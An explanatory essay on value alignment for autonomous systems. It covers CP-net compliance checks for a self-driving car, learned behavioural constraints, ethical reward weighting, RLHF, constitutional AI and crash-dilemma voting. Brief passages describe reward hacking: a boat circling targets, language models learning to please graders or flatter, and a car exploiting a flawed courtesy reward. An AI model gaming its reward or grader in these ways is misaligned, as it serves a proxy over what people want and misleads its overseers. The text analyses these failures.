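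Fifth place makes the passenger's loss look larger than it is. His CP-net ranks only his favourite trip above the slow, wide trip by the main road, which best fits the principles. The other three trips come before it because the engineer sorted by speed first. If she had sorted by speed last, it would have come second. The same correction can therefore move the passenger down one place or four, which is another reason to want figures for the claim that quality does not significantly degrade.

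In La Forgia's notes, the user moves down "to less preferred decisions", which could mean that the search starts below the favourite. This would rule out the trip that caused the trouble, but with a tolerance of two the car would then choose the second trip on the list, which still goes past the children at the limit and also takes the shortcut past the school. That trip is worse than the favourite by both the passenger's preferences and the principles, so the search should start at the top of the list.

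A real compromise needs at least two disagreements. Suppose another passenger, Clara, wants to drive at the limit and squeeze past the cyclist, but agrees with the principles about the main road. Her preferences are more than 0.3 from the principles on every measure in the table above, whatever the order of the features. Her favourite trip differs on two features from the best trip under the principles, so with a tolerance of one, the car must follow the principles on one of them.

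If Clara ranks speed above room, the car drives past the children at the speed limit and gives the cyclist plenty of room. With the opposite ranking, it slows down for the children and squeezes past the cyclist. So Clara's priorities determine who benefits from the correction, even if the community cares much more about the children.

*Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) describes the resulting decision as compliant with the ethical principles and close enough to the individual's preferences. But the procedure does not guarantee compliance when the tolerance is above zero. Clara's compromise, for example, is close to what the principles favour but goes against one of them.

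Weighting the features would help. Suppose the car uses the earlier penalties of 5 for speed, 4 for room and 2 for route, and accepts the first trip on the user's list with a total penalty of at most 4. The first passenger gets the slow, wide trip by the main road. Clara gets the slow, narrow trip by the main road, whichever way her features are ordered. The children are safer in both cases, but this method requires someone to choose numerical penalties, which CP-nets were meant to avoid.

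### What the preference threshold adds

The preference threshold protects nobody, because its only effect is to exempt some people from the check in step 5. If the car skipped step 4 and went straight to step 5 for every user, its decisions would stay the same for users whose preferences fail the preference threshold. For those whose preferences pass, the car would now check the favourite outcome, which the original procedure adopts unchecked.

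For example, Ana's favourite trip means squeezing the cyclist. Her preferences are well within the threshold of 0.3, so the car takes that trip without applying the decision check, whose tolerance of zero would have ruled it out. Ben's preferences are just as far from the principles, but his favourite trip is also the one ranked first under them, so it would have passed the decision check anyway.

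Rossi and Mattei write that the ethical boundary should intervene when a person's preferences suggest actions that are too unethical. This condition concerns only actions, whereas step 4 tests the whole preference ordering, most of which the car will never act on.

The exemption still has some advantages. It covers every choice on the journey, including what to do if a road is closed, and it leaves the user more freedom. People often treat each other this way, trusting a generally considerate friend without examining everything she does. But a friend can notice that a particular choice would be dangerous, while a car that has approved its passenger's preferences as a whole does not check each choice separately.

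### Who sets the thresholds, and what the numbers mean

Rossi and Loreggia see an advantage in keeping preferences and principles separate, because different agents can then supply them. The passenger might provide his preferences and a public authority the principles. The procedure takes the thresholds as given, so someone must set those too. If the manufacturer sets them, it can give its customers more freedom, to the detriment of others, without changing the principles. A regulator that approved the principles would therefore also have to approve the thresholds, the measure of distance and the order of the features.

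Whoever sets a threshold would have trouble knowing what it permits. With three independent features and *p* at 0.5, the exact distance can only be 0, 0.375, 0.625 or 1, for disagreement about none, one, two or all three of the features. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 therefore both require complete agreement, although 0.3 looks more permissive. A threshold of 0.4 allows disagreement about any one feature.

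An authority cannot always set a threshold by collecting examples of preferences that people find acceptable and unacceptable and choosing a number that divides them. People might accept a passenger who wants to signal late but not one who wants to speed past children, and no number separates these two preferences because both are at the same distance.

The meaning of a threshold also changes with the number of features. Suppose the engineer adds signalling and then dipping the headlights to the trip, and the passenger agrees with the principles about both.

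| Features | Exact distance | I-CPD | Result at 0.3, exact distance | Result at 0.3, I-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.333 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 4 | 0.321 | 0.25 | Rejected | Accepted |
| 5 | 0.293 | 0.2 | Accepted | Accepted |

The car will drive past the children just as fast with five features as with three, but agreement about added features such as headlights lowers both distances, because each is a kind of average over many comparisons. A manufacturer could therefore get almost any single preference approved under I-CPD by adding enough features that nobody disagrees about. The exact distance is somewhat harder to lower this way because, for independent features, it stays above a quarter whenever there is any disagreement. But a threshold of a quarter or less would then reject the late signaller however many features there were.

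Loreggia and colleagues point out in their work on CPMetric that a small change to a CP-net can produce a very different ordering, depending on the feature it concerns. A passenger who revises one entry in a table may therefore go from full approval to rejection.

In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia and colleagues consider a comparison that needs no threshold. The program takes three nets, representing the user's preferences, the ethical constraints and a proposed course of action, and decides whether the action is closer to the preferences or to the constraints. They call this task necessary for value alignment systems, but it would be a perverse way to test what the car may do.

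A course of action that matches the first passenger's preferences exactly is at a distance of 0 from his preferences and 0.375 from the principles, so it counts as closer to the preferences. For a passenger who opposes the principles on all three features, the same course of action is at a distance of 0.625 from his preferences and 0.375 from the principles, so it counts as closer to the principles. The car could then speed past the children for the passenger with the worst preferences but not for the one who nearly agrees with the principles.

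### When the best choice is unavailable or the car is mistaken

When every trip is available, the search in step 5 always succeeds, because the principles' favourite is on the user's list. If a burst pipe closes the main road, the favourite is no longer available. The slow, wide trip by the shortcut is now the best the car can do, but it differs from the favourite on one feature. With a tolerance of zero, the car would reach the end of the list without finding an acceptable trip.

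The remedy is to compare each trip with the remaining trip that ranks highest under the principles. The slow, wide trip by the shortcut then has a distance of zero, and the car takes it.

This guarantees an answer, but the answer may not be acceptable. If the brakes have failed and every available path would hit someone, the car will find the least bad path and accept it as perfectly aligned. On the road, a designer would need a separate fallback for cases where every option is bad, such as the minimal-risk state that German law requires. The car should also record that it used the fallback, so nobody mistakes the result for normal operation.

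Neither threshold can detect an error about what is happening, because both apply to the car's own description of its options. After the remote assistant gave the Waymo car in Austin the wrong answer about the school bus, the car's description contained no reason to wait. Driving on would therefore have matched the principles' top-ranked option on every feature, and a two-threshold procedure would have approved it.

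Greene and colleagues would limit the probability of violating an ethical law, which suits this problem better. A car that estimated a one in ten chance that the shapes by the road were children would have to treat them as children. However, this limit protects people only if the car's estimate reflects its uncertainty, and the assistant's answer would have removed that uncertainty from the estimate.

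### Putting hard constraints first

The obvious way to prevent a serious wrong is to exclude it before measuring anything. Suppose the authority makes driving slowly past children a hard constraint. The car then discards the four trips at the speed limit and compares preferences with principles over the remaining four.

| Passenger | Exact distance over all eight trips | Exact distance over the four slow trips |
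|---|---|---|
| First passenger | 0.375 | 0 |
| Ana | 0.196 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.196 | 0 |
| Clara | 0.625 | 0.5 |

This is a considerable improvement. With a preference threshold of 0.3, the car can now follow the first passenger's preferences, because the only thing he wanted that conflicts with the principles is no longer available. This also distinguishes Ana from Ben. Ben wanted a narrow pass only on trips at the limit, so his wish no longer matters, while Ana's wish to squeeze past the cyclist makes up half of what remains to be decided.

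The improvement depends on recalculating the distance after removing the forbidden trips. If the car used the original distances, it would still approve Ana's preferences and reject the first passenger's.

But hard constraints prevent only the wrongs that somebody has listed, so the problem of choosing a tolerance comes back with the cyclist. The car now rejects the preferences of Ana and Clara, who both like the slow, narrow trip by the main road best. That trip differs from the best trip under the principles in one feature, so the car accepts it with a tolerance of one but must pass wide with a tolerance of zero.

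They also raise the ambulance problem again, since a ban on mounting the pavement would exclude the manoeuvre before the car could weigh the patient's interests. Putting hard constraints first therefore works best for a short list of serious wrongs that are rarely justified. But it does make the authority state in words what it considers intolerable, and the public can debate "never drive fast past children" more easily than a distance of 0.3.

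In a set of slides, Rossi sketches a threshold-free alternative that merges the two CP-nets and gives the moral order priority. Preferences then affect the decision only where they are consistent with the ethical theory.

One way to do this for the trip is to keep the principles' ranking of 19 pairs and use the passenger's preferences to rank as many of the other 9 as possible. This ranks 5 more pairs and leaves 4 unranked. The best option under the principles stays first, and the passenger's favourite comes second. Whenever the car could take the main road, drive slowly past the children and leave plenty of room, it would do so. The passenger's preferences would matter only when that option was unavailable.

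This is simpler than the two-threshold procedure, and it cannot approve a trip when another available trip ranks higher under the principles. But the passenger gets no compromise on anything the principles cover, however trivial. He also decides whatever the principles don't cover, so the car would still drive fast past the children in the case where the road narrows.

### Warning, suggesting and blocking

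Rossi and Mattei write that the ethical boundary should "suggest (or enforce)" alternatives, which leaves open whether the car's user may refuse the better decision the procedure has found. A system can intervene at three strengths.

The car can warn the passenger that driving past the children at the speed limit departs from the principles, and leave the choice to him. To do this, it only has to compare the nets and detect the deviation. It can also suggest an alternative, such as the slow trip, perhaps with an estimate of how much later he will get home. This requires searching for the alternative, but he can still turn it down. If the car blocks his choice, it drives slowly whatever he wants.

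Suggestions suit the hiring committee that Loreggia and colleagues describe, because its members know things about the candidates that no CP-net contains and are accountable for whom they appoint. They may reconsider if the system shows them that their ranking departs from the diversity guidelines and suggests one that departs less.

In the car example, the warning goes to the passenger, who gains by ignoring it, while the children by the road have no say. A passenger who can dismiss every warning has something like the ethical knob that Reed and colleagues oppose. The abstract of *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* uses firmer wording than Rossi and Mattei, stating that principles should override preferences when the two conflict. Of the three strengths, only blocking ensures that they do.

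Mistakes also do more harm when the car blocks a decision than when it only warns. If the car wrongly detects that the pavement is occupied, a warning briefly distracts the person in charge, while a block may delay the ambulance. A designer could therefore make the car's response stronger when the wrong is more serious and the car is more confident in its perception. The car might block driving fast past children, suggest waiting for a better place to overtake the cyclist, and only mention a late signal. But the designer can't determine which of these is serious from a distance between nets or a count of features.

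Warnings and suggestions also need someone to receive them. The Waymo car in Austin was empty, so it could only have sent them to the remote assistant, who had already misread the scene.

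## Learning to comply from examples, rewards and written rules

The two-threshold procedure starts from a CP-net of the principles, so somebody must first list the features that matter and the better value of each. Often nobody can do this. A parent may know at once whether a film suits her son without being able to say why, and a considerate driver may find it easier to show how she treats a queue of waiting cars than to write it down. In such cases, engineers can let a program learn the limits from examples, or add an ethical term to the reward it tries to maximise. They can also train language models on people's comparisons and on principles written in ordinary prose.

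These methods rely largely on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. A rule called the reward function sets these numbers. The program gradually finds a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that brings a high total reward.

### Learning a teacher's limits

*Incorporating Behavioral Constraints in Online AI Systems* (Balakrishnan, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) presents a recommender for cases like the parent's. It treats recommending as a contextual bandit problem, in which the program repeatedly receives a description of the situation, chooses one option and receives the reward for that option only. The program has to balance trying uncertain options against repeating those that have earned high rewards.

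The program first goes through a teaching phase, in which it makes a fixed number of choices and a teacher tells it whether each was allowed. From the answers it learns to estimate how acceptable an option is. The teacher then leaves, and the program receives only the ordinary reward, such as a viewer's rating of a film. From then on it picks the option with the highest value of

σ × estimated reward + (1 − σ) × estimated acceptability.

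The designer sets σ between 0, where only the teacher's limits count, and 1, where only the reward counts. Suppose a car estimates that closing the gap at a side road has a reward of 0.9 and an acceptability of 0.1, while leaving a gap has a reward of 0.4 and an acceptability of 0.9. It leaves the gap if σ is below about 0.62 and closes it if σ is higher. If both estimates range from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.25, a higher reward can outweigh a difference in acceptability only when that difference is less than a third. The teacher's limits are therefore soft constraints, even if the teacher meant them to be absolute.

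For the main experiment, the researchers took 1,000 films and 100 users from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. They filled in the missing ratings statistically and gave the users random ages in line with census figures. They made up a table of genres forbidden to each age group. A film was forbidden to an age group if any of its genres was. The program saw the teacher's answers but never the table itself. For comparison, another program had the table and always obeyed it.

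The results below are for 50,000 recommendations after 100,000 teaching examples, averaged over five runs. Regret is the average reward lost compared with the best available choice.

| Program | Regret | Forbidden recommendations | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0 | 0.284 | 489 | 1.0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 0.220 | 542 | 1.1% |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.206 | 734 | 1.5% |
| σ = 0.75 | 0.201 | 2,413 | 4.8% |
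| σ = 1 | 0.171 | 22,900 | 45.8% |
| Given the table of limits | 0.207 | 0 | 0% |

Learning from examples worked fairly well here, given that a program that ignored the limits broke them almost half the time. But more examples did not reliably help. With σ at 0.25, the trained program made 572 forbidden recommendations after 5,000 examples, 180 after 75,000 and 542 after 100,000.

In these runs, the program chose which options to show the teacher during the teaching phase, favouring those it predicted the teacher would approve. To the researchers' surprise, a version that chose options at random learned the limits better. With σ at 0.25 and 100,000 examples, it made no forbidden recommendations. A likely reason is that a program that favours approved options soon stops showing the teacher those it predicts are forbidden, so it learns little about where the boundary lies. A parent who marks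 only suitable films may cause the same problem.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested the method on records of patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The program had to choose a low, medium or high dose. The researchers randomly assigned two invented characteristics to the patients and forbade any dose for a patient with both. The program earned reward only by prescribing the correct dose, so obeying the rule always meant giving up reward. With σ at 0.25 and 50,000 examples, it made about 75 mistakes per 1,000 decisions. Even if that error rate is tolerable in recommending films, it would be alarming in a hospital or on a road.

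The researchers prove an upper bound on the program's regret, but they prove no bound on how often it breaks the limits.

### Switching between two policies

A bandit treats each choice separately, but a car's choice at one junction affects what it can do at the next. In *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018) extended the idea to sequences of actions, using the video game Pac-Man. The player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After swallowing a capsule, the player can eat the ghosts for a while, earning 200 points each. The researchers decided that Pac-Man should not eat ghosts, and conveyed this rule only through examples of play.

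Their system learns one policy by playing for points. To learn a second policy that obeys the rule, it uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, then trains on that function. At every step, a controller chooses which policy moves Pac-Man. The controller learns from a weighted sum of the game's reward and the learned constraint reward, with weights 1 − λ and λ, and its choice depends on each policy's expected future reward as well as the immediate reward.

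On its own, the points policy averaged 1,676 points per game out of a possible 2,170. The constraint policy averaged 1,269 points and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. The maximum score without eating ghosts was 1,370.

The researchers then varied λ. The combined system ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower, and almost none when it was above 0.22. A designer who set λ to 0.2 to give the rule a modest influence would have got almost no compliance. Such a threshold depends on the sizes of the two rewards, so designers may have to find it by testing.

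With moderate values of λ, the controller used the constraint policy whenever a ghost was scared and the points policy the rest of the time, when breaking the rule was impossible. Similarly, a car could favor its passenger's wish for speed on an empty road and follow the learned limits near children. Noothigattu and colleagues kept two policies, rather than training one on the sum of the two rewards, so that an observer can see which policy is in control at any moment. They concede that the policies themselves may be hard to interpret.

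The examples came from a program rather than from people. The researchers trained it with a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, made 3 per cent of its moves random to imitate human error, and recorded 100 games. They also supplied the features from which the learner could build a reward function: dots eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing. The controller's only input was the distance to the nearest scared ghost. Without a feature for eating ghosts, the reward function could not have represented the rule. So this method, like a CP-net, depends on somebody choosing the right features.

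The learned reward function also differed from the one behind the examples. It made eating a ghost about four times as bad as losing the game, while the program that produced the examples treated it as at most twice as bad. This made little visible difference to Pac-Man's play, because either penalty is enough to keep it away from scared ghosts.

This is a general problem because many reward functions can account for the same behaviour, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. A car trained on drivers who slow down on the shortcut past the school may have learned to protect children or to avoid the discomfort of speed bumps. Its behaviour will be the same in either case until it reaches a school street without bumps.

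### Adding an ethical reward

Engineers can avoid this ambiguity by writing the ethical reward themselves, but they then have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the system's own goal. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates a method by Manel Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for finding a sufficient weight.

The method gives each action an individual reward, for progress towards the goal, and an ethical reward. The ethical reward has a normative part, which deducts a point for each norm the action breaks, and an evaluative part, which adds at most one point for praiseworthy conduct. In a simple test case, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. The agent loses a point if it throws the rubbish at a passer-by and gains one if it takes it to a bin. Tossing the rubbish aside where it hits nobody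 earns nothing, because it is permissible but not praiseworthy.

A policy is ethical-optimal if it has the highest possible total ethical reward and, among the policies that share that total, the highest total individual reward. The method multiplies the ethical reward by a weight *w* and adds the result to the individual reward. It looks for the smallest *w* above which every policy with the highest combined total is ethical-optimal.

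Suppose the car at the side road has only two actions.

| Action | Individual reward | Ethical reward | Total, *w* = 3 | Total, *w* = 4 | Total, *w* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the gap | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Leave a gap | 6 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

With a weight of 3, the car closes the gap. With a weight of 4, the totals are equal, so it may do either. With any weight above 4, it leaves the gap. The critical weight is the individual reward the car gives up by leaving the gap divided by the ethical reward it gains, which here is 4/1 = 4.

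For a longer task, the program compares whole policies. It first finds the convex hull, which contains every policy that is best for some positive weight. It then takes the two with the highest ethical totals and calculates the weight at which they tie. It can ignore the others because, along the hull, each further unit of ethical reward requires giving up at least as much individual reward as the one before. If letting in a first driver means giving up 2 units of individual reward and letting in a second means giving up another 4, a weight high enough to make letting in the second worthwhile does the same for the first.

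A weight found in this way gives the ethical reward strict priority within the modelled environment, so no delay that can occur there is long enough to make the car close the gap. The engineer can then use an ordinary learning algorithm, which maximises a single number.

The proof assumes that the car can always avoid breaking a norm while earning as much praise as possible, so it doesn't cover the ambulance case if staying in the road breaks one norm and mounting the pavement breaks another. Finding the hull also requires a model of what each action leads to, which is feasible for a small grid but much harder for a city. The result applies to optimal policies, so it doesn't cover a program that stops learning before it finds one.

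A more basic difficulty is that the policy is only as ethical as the reward. Suppose ten drivers are waiting, and for each one the car lets in, it loses 4 points and earns an ethical reward of 1. With a weight of 5 on the ethical reward, every driver adds 1 to the total, so the car waits until the side road is empty, however long the queue behind it. Nobody expects a considerate driver to do that, but the method defines this policy as ethical-optimal. If the engineer has foreseen the problem, she could reward the car only for the first driver it lets in at each junction. The boat that circled the same targets instead of racing exploited a similar flaw in its reward function.

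A plan with a high total can also include unacceptable moments. Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, consider a tanker that carries water to four villages in a drought. A delivery plan may be fair on average and still leave a village, at some point, without enough water for basic needs. They therefore set limits on each step. One is that the fairness of the distribution must never fall below a minimum. Another is that every action must lead to a distribution nearly as fair as the best available at that step, within a margin the designer chooses.

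Similar limits would stop a car from offsetting one dangerous pass with a week of courteous driving. But the learning algorithm for the minimum is designed only to keep violations rare, so it offers less certainty than a rule that removes forbidden actions before the system chooses.

### Keeping values separate

Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single reward is a poor basis for alignment when values or the people affected are in conflict. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead gives each action a separate reward for each objective. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends this approach to keep ethical trade-offs explicit. A Pareto method can discard dominated policies, which are worse than another policy on at least one objective and better on none, without anyone deciding how much time a gain in safety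 is worth.

Usually several policies remain, and somebody has to choose between them. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) notes that such methods find the efficient trade-offs but don't settle which to deploy. One way to choose is to put the values in order of priority. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, extend the weighting method to several values at once. Their example is an autonomous vehicle with the values of safety, comfort and achievement (pursuing its own objective). The vehicle learned different behaviour depending on how they ordered the values.

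Another approach is to learn the weights from people. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) start from demonstrations by people who follow different social norms. Their method, MORAL, keeps a range of possible weights and adjusts the policy interactively towards a person's preferences. It produces a single policy, and no other policy can do better on one objective without doing worse on another. They tested it on simulated delivery and emergency tasks in which norms conflict.

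In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) try to represent the values of a whole society. They assume that its members broadly agree on what each value means but disagree about how important it is. Each member compares pairs of trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions, and says which is better on each value and which is better overall. The program uses the answers to learn one reward function per value, group members with similar priorities and train a policy for each group.

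Researchers use comparisons because demonstrations mostly show the best behaviour. A program that has seen only good driving may be unable to tell a minor fault from a serious one. A self-driving car needs to make that distinction when the main road is closed or when it has already hit something.

In one of their tests, a car had to reach its destination while respecting pedestrians and avoiding bumps. The society had 28 simulated members with 14 different sets of weights. The researchers measured errors with a measure much like the Kendall tau distance. The program matched about 91 per cent of the members' overall comparisons, 88 to 89 per cent of those on achievement and safety, and 75 per cent of those on comfort. It needed four to six groups.

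These members were easier to learn from than people would be, because the researchers generated their answers from shared reward functions and fixed weights, as the method assumes. Real passengers may disagree about whether passing a cyclist at 1.5 metres is safe. In some cases, two groups with different priorities ended up with the same policy.

The learned weights are also still subjective preferences. To turn them into imposed principles, somebody must decide how to combine the groups' judgements.

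### Training language models on comparisons

A language model can give so many different answers to a request that nobody could rank them all or describe them with a few features. Developers therefore show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They usually turn the choices into rewards with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring answer A to answer B is

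P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where *r* is the reward of an answer. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use the same formula to compare their simulated car's trajectories, with *r* as the total reward along each one. If A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1, the probability is about 0.73. If the rewards are equal, it is 0.5.

The developers adjust a reward model, which is a neural network, until its probabilities fit the recorded choices. Then they train the language model to produce answers with high rewards. They commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original language model, because the reward model is less reliable for answers unlike those that people compared.

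The formula uses only differences in reward, which don't show whether people disagree with each other or are each undecided. Suppose 70 out of 100 people firmly prefer a cautious answer to a frank one, and the other 30 firmly prefer the frank one. The fitted difference in reward is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. It would be the same if all 100 were undecided and each had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the cautious answer. In both cases, a model that simply maximises reward learns to give the cautious answer every time, so the 30 people's preference in the first case has no effect on which answer it gives.

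Like weighted constraints, the formula also has no place for answers that people find incomparable.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues observe that rewards inferred from human feedback generally have no explicit link to particular values or ethical principles. People may choose an answer because it is honest, or because it is long, confident or flattering. If flattery raises the reward, training will produce more of it. The school street example has the same ambiguity, but here training also steers the language model towards whatever the reward model overvalues.

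### Training language models on written principles

Some developers write down the principles they want these comparisons to follow. In 2022 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a method called constitutional AI. A model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticises the draft using one of the principles and rewrites it. The developers train the model on the rewritten answers. The model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and the developers train the reward model on its choices instead of human judgements of harmfulness.

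This method uses the written rules to help create training examples. OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", described in 2024, also teaches the model the rules themselves. A model receives a request with the relevant part of a written specification, and reasons about how the rules apply before answering. Another model grades the answer against the rules. OpenAI then trains on the good examples with the specification removed from the request, so that the model has to recall the rules.

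The documents combine the kinds of rule that CP-nets and constraints represent separately. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution has a short list of hard constraints. For most other matters, it gives reasons and relies on the model's judgement, and it generally puts safety and ethics ahead of helpfulness. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. A business using the model and its customers can change many of the defaults but cannot override the highest-ranked rules. In the terms of the car example, such documents let users' preferences decide within limits that users did not set.

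Writing the rules in prose makes them open-textured again. A principle such as "avoid unnecessary harm" leaves as much to judgement as "due care" does, and the model makes that judgement afresh for each request. Unlike a car's program that looks up a CP-net for each decision, a trained language model doesn't normally check its answer against the document line by line, although its developers have tried to make it behave as if it did.

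Compliance should therefore be measured. A tester can write requests that make each provision hard to follow and have people or another model grade the answers. The resulting compliance rate depends on which requests the tester thought of. A grader that learned from the same document as the model may share the model's misreadings, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than an independent check.

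### How the methods compare

The CP-net for the principles had no entry for a horse and rider, and a hand-written ethical reward that mentions only cyclists doesn't cover them either. A program that learned acceptability from examples will treat the horse like whatever it most resembles in the features the engineers chose, perhaps a cyclist or a slow van. Written principles are the most likely to handle this case, because a model trained on the reason for leaving room could apply it to a horse, but engineers would have to test whether it does.

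The methods rank differently on guarantees. Only the weighted ethical reward has a proof that optimal behaviour will be ethical, and the proof depends on a correct model, an available ethical policy and a well-written reward. The film recommender has bounds only on lost reward. Language model developers can report test results, but these don't prove how a model will answer the next request.

Each method allows a different kind of explanation when a passenger asks why the car slowed down. The bandit can provide its estimates of reward and acceptability, but not why the teacher disapproved. The Pac-Man controller can show which policy was in charge. With a hand-written reward, an engineer can point to the norm that the car would have lost a point for breaking. A language model can generate the fullest answer and quote the relevant principle, but that answer is another output of the same training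 and may not describe what produced the decision.

All these methods are open to exploitation, because each maximises a number that stands in for what people want. The recommender will tend to pick highly rated films whose acceptability it has overestimated, and once the teacher is gone, nothing corrects the mistake. The car with the hand-written reward keeps letting others out until the side road is empty. A language model can learn to write whatever its grader scores highly. Separate rewards for separate values make such faults easier to notice, but only if an engineer checks the totals and sees, for example, that the one for courtesy is suspiciously high.

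Rossi and Mattei want engineers to be free to combine learned goals with written boundaries, and the film experiment gives some support for this. The program with the table of forbidden genres broke no limits, while the one that learned from examples with σ at 0.5 broke them 734 times, with almost the same regret. When people can state a limit precisely, such as a ban on driving on an occupied pavement, a car gains little by learning it from examples.

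## Choosing the principles that society imposes

In the trip example, the principles favour driving slowly past children because somebody filled in the tables that way. Nothing in the two-threshold procedure establishes that they should. The weighted ethical reward does not justify its principles either, and neither do ethical goal functions, whose values a ministry would set. One way to choose principles is to collect many people's judgements and combine them. Another is to start from a value such as safety and test which proposed rules serve it. With either method, people who dislike the result can ask why they should accept it.

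### A vote on crash dilemmas

A car's brakes have failed. If it keeps going, it will crash into a wall, and the three people inside, including a child, will die. If it swerves, it will kill both an athlete crossing against the lights and the dog he is walking. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, start from this choice. Philosophers have debated the relevant principles for centuries without agreeing, so they propose to automate the decision by combining people's opinions. Their system has four steps:

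1. Ask people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Use each person's answers to learn a model of how that person would compare any two outcomes.
3. Combine the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the summary model to choose an outcome.

The car would reach the fourth step only if it had no technical way to avoid the harm and the law did not settle what to do.

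The comparisons came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors 13 dilemmas per session, each about a car with failed brakes. The researchers had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. They described each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether they were crossing legally, and how many belonged to each of 20 types, such as pregnant women, female doctors and dogs.

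A person's model gives each outcome a score by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results. If β is the person's list of weights, and *x* and *z* are two outcomes, the probability that the person prefers *x* is

P(x over z) = Φ(β · x − β · z).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 1 into about 0.84. The summary model uses the average of everyone's weights. In an emergency, the car chooses the available outcome with the highest average score.

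Suppose the car must hit either two pedestrians crossing on red or one crossing on green. Three voters each score both options by subtracting a penalty for every death and adding back an allowance if the victims were crossing on red.

| Voter | Penalty per death | Allowance for red | Score, two on red | Score, one on green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
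| Third | 3.5 | 0.5 | −6.5 | −3.5 |
| Average | 2.33 | 2 | −2.67 | −2.33 |

The first two voters favour hitting the two pedestrians on red. If all three voted as their models predict, that outcome would receive about 56 per cent of the votes on average. Averaging the weights nevertheless leads to hitting the one on green, because the third voter's scores are so far apart. The model treats consistent answers as strong preferences, so a person who always saves the larger number has more influence than one whose answers vary.

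With only 14 answers per person and 23 features, some set of weights will often fit all the answers. Doubling those weights fits the answers even better, so the size of the weights, and with it the person's influence, depends on how the engineer limits the fitting.

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the averaging step on 3,000 dilemmas. The summary model agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time when there were two possible outcomes, and 95.1 per cent of the time when there were ten. Conflicts like the one in the table were therefore rare. But these figures compare one model with others, and the researchers could not check what the 1.3 million people would have chosen. In a simulation with 20 features and 30 comparisons per voter, the learned models picked the same winner as the voters' true preferences only 74.6 per cent of the time. Real visitors to the website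 had supplied about half as many comparisons per person.

Choosing a voting rule is normally difficult, because different rules can elect different winners from the same votes. The researchers prove that the choice hardly matters when the votes are generated by the summary model. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike, and never penalises an outcome for rising in somebody's ranking, will then accept the outcome with the highest average score as a winner. The theorem does not apply to the three individual voters in the table, a majority of whom preferred a different outcome.

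In the summary model, an outcome's averaged score does not depend on what else is possible, so removing losing outcomes cannot change the winner. Ordinary voting can lack this useful property. Under the Borda count, for example, an outcome gets more points the higher a voter ranks it. Suppose half the voters rank five outcomes in the order *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w*, and the other half in the order *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*. The Borda winner is *x*, but if *u* and *v* become impossible, the winner is *y*. A car that switched from one victim to another for that reason would be hard to defend.

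Noothigattu and colleagues concede that visitors to the website may have been badly informed or hasty. They had better data from a related project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, in which a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff compared ways of allocating food. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

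Voters are also asked whether gender and profession should affect who lives. German law forbids a car to weigh lives by personal characteristics, and an engineer could comply by setting the weights for these features to zero. The voters' answers gave the features some weight, so the reason for setting them to zero would come from the law.

### How moral preferences differ between countries

The website's original purpose was to find out how people judge such dilemmas. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported the results in *The Moral Machine experiment*, drawing on 40 million decisions in ten languages by people in 233 countries and territories. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists the nine preferences they found in order of strength. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over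 the old. The next were for sparing people who obey the law, people of high social status, people of healthy weight, women, and pedestrians. The weakest was for letting the car continue on its course.

The countries fell into three clusters. The Western cluster covers most of North America, Europe and the Commonwealth, and the Eastern cluster covers most of Asia. The Southern cluster broadly covers Central and South America and territories once under French leadership. Participants in the Western cluster were much more likely to show a strong preference for saving the larger number. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. These differences correlated with countries' institutions and cultural traits.

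*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) collected 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but their strength varied considerably.

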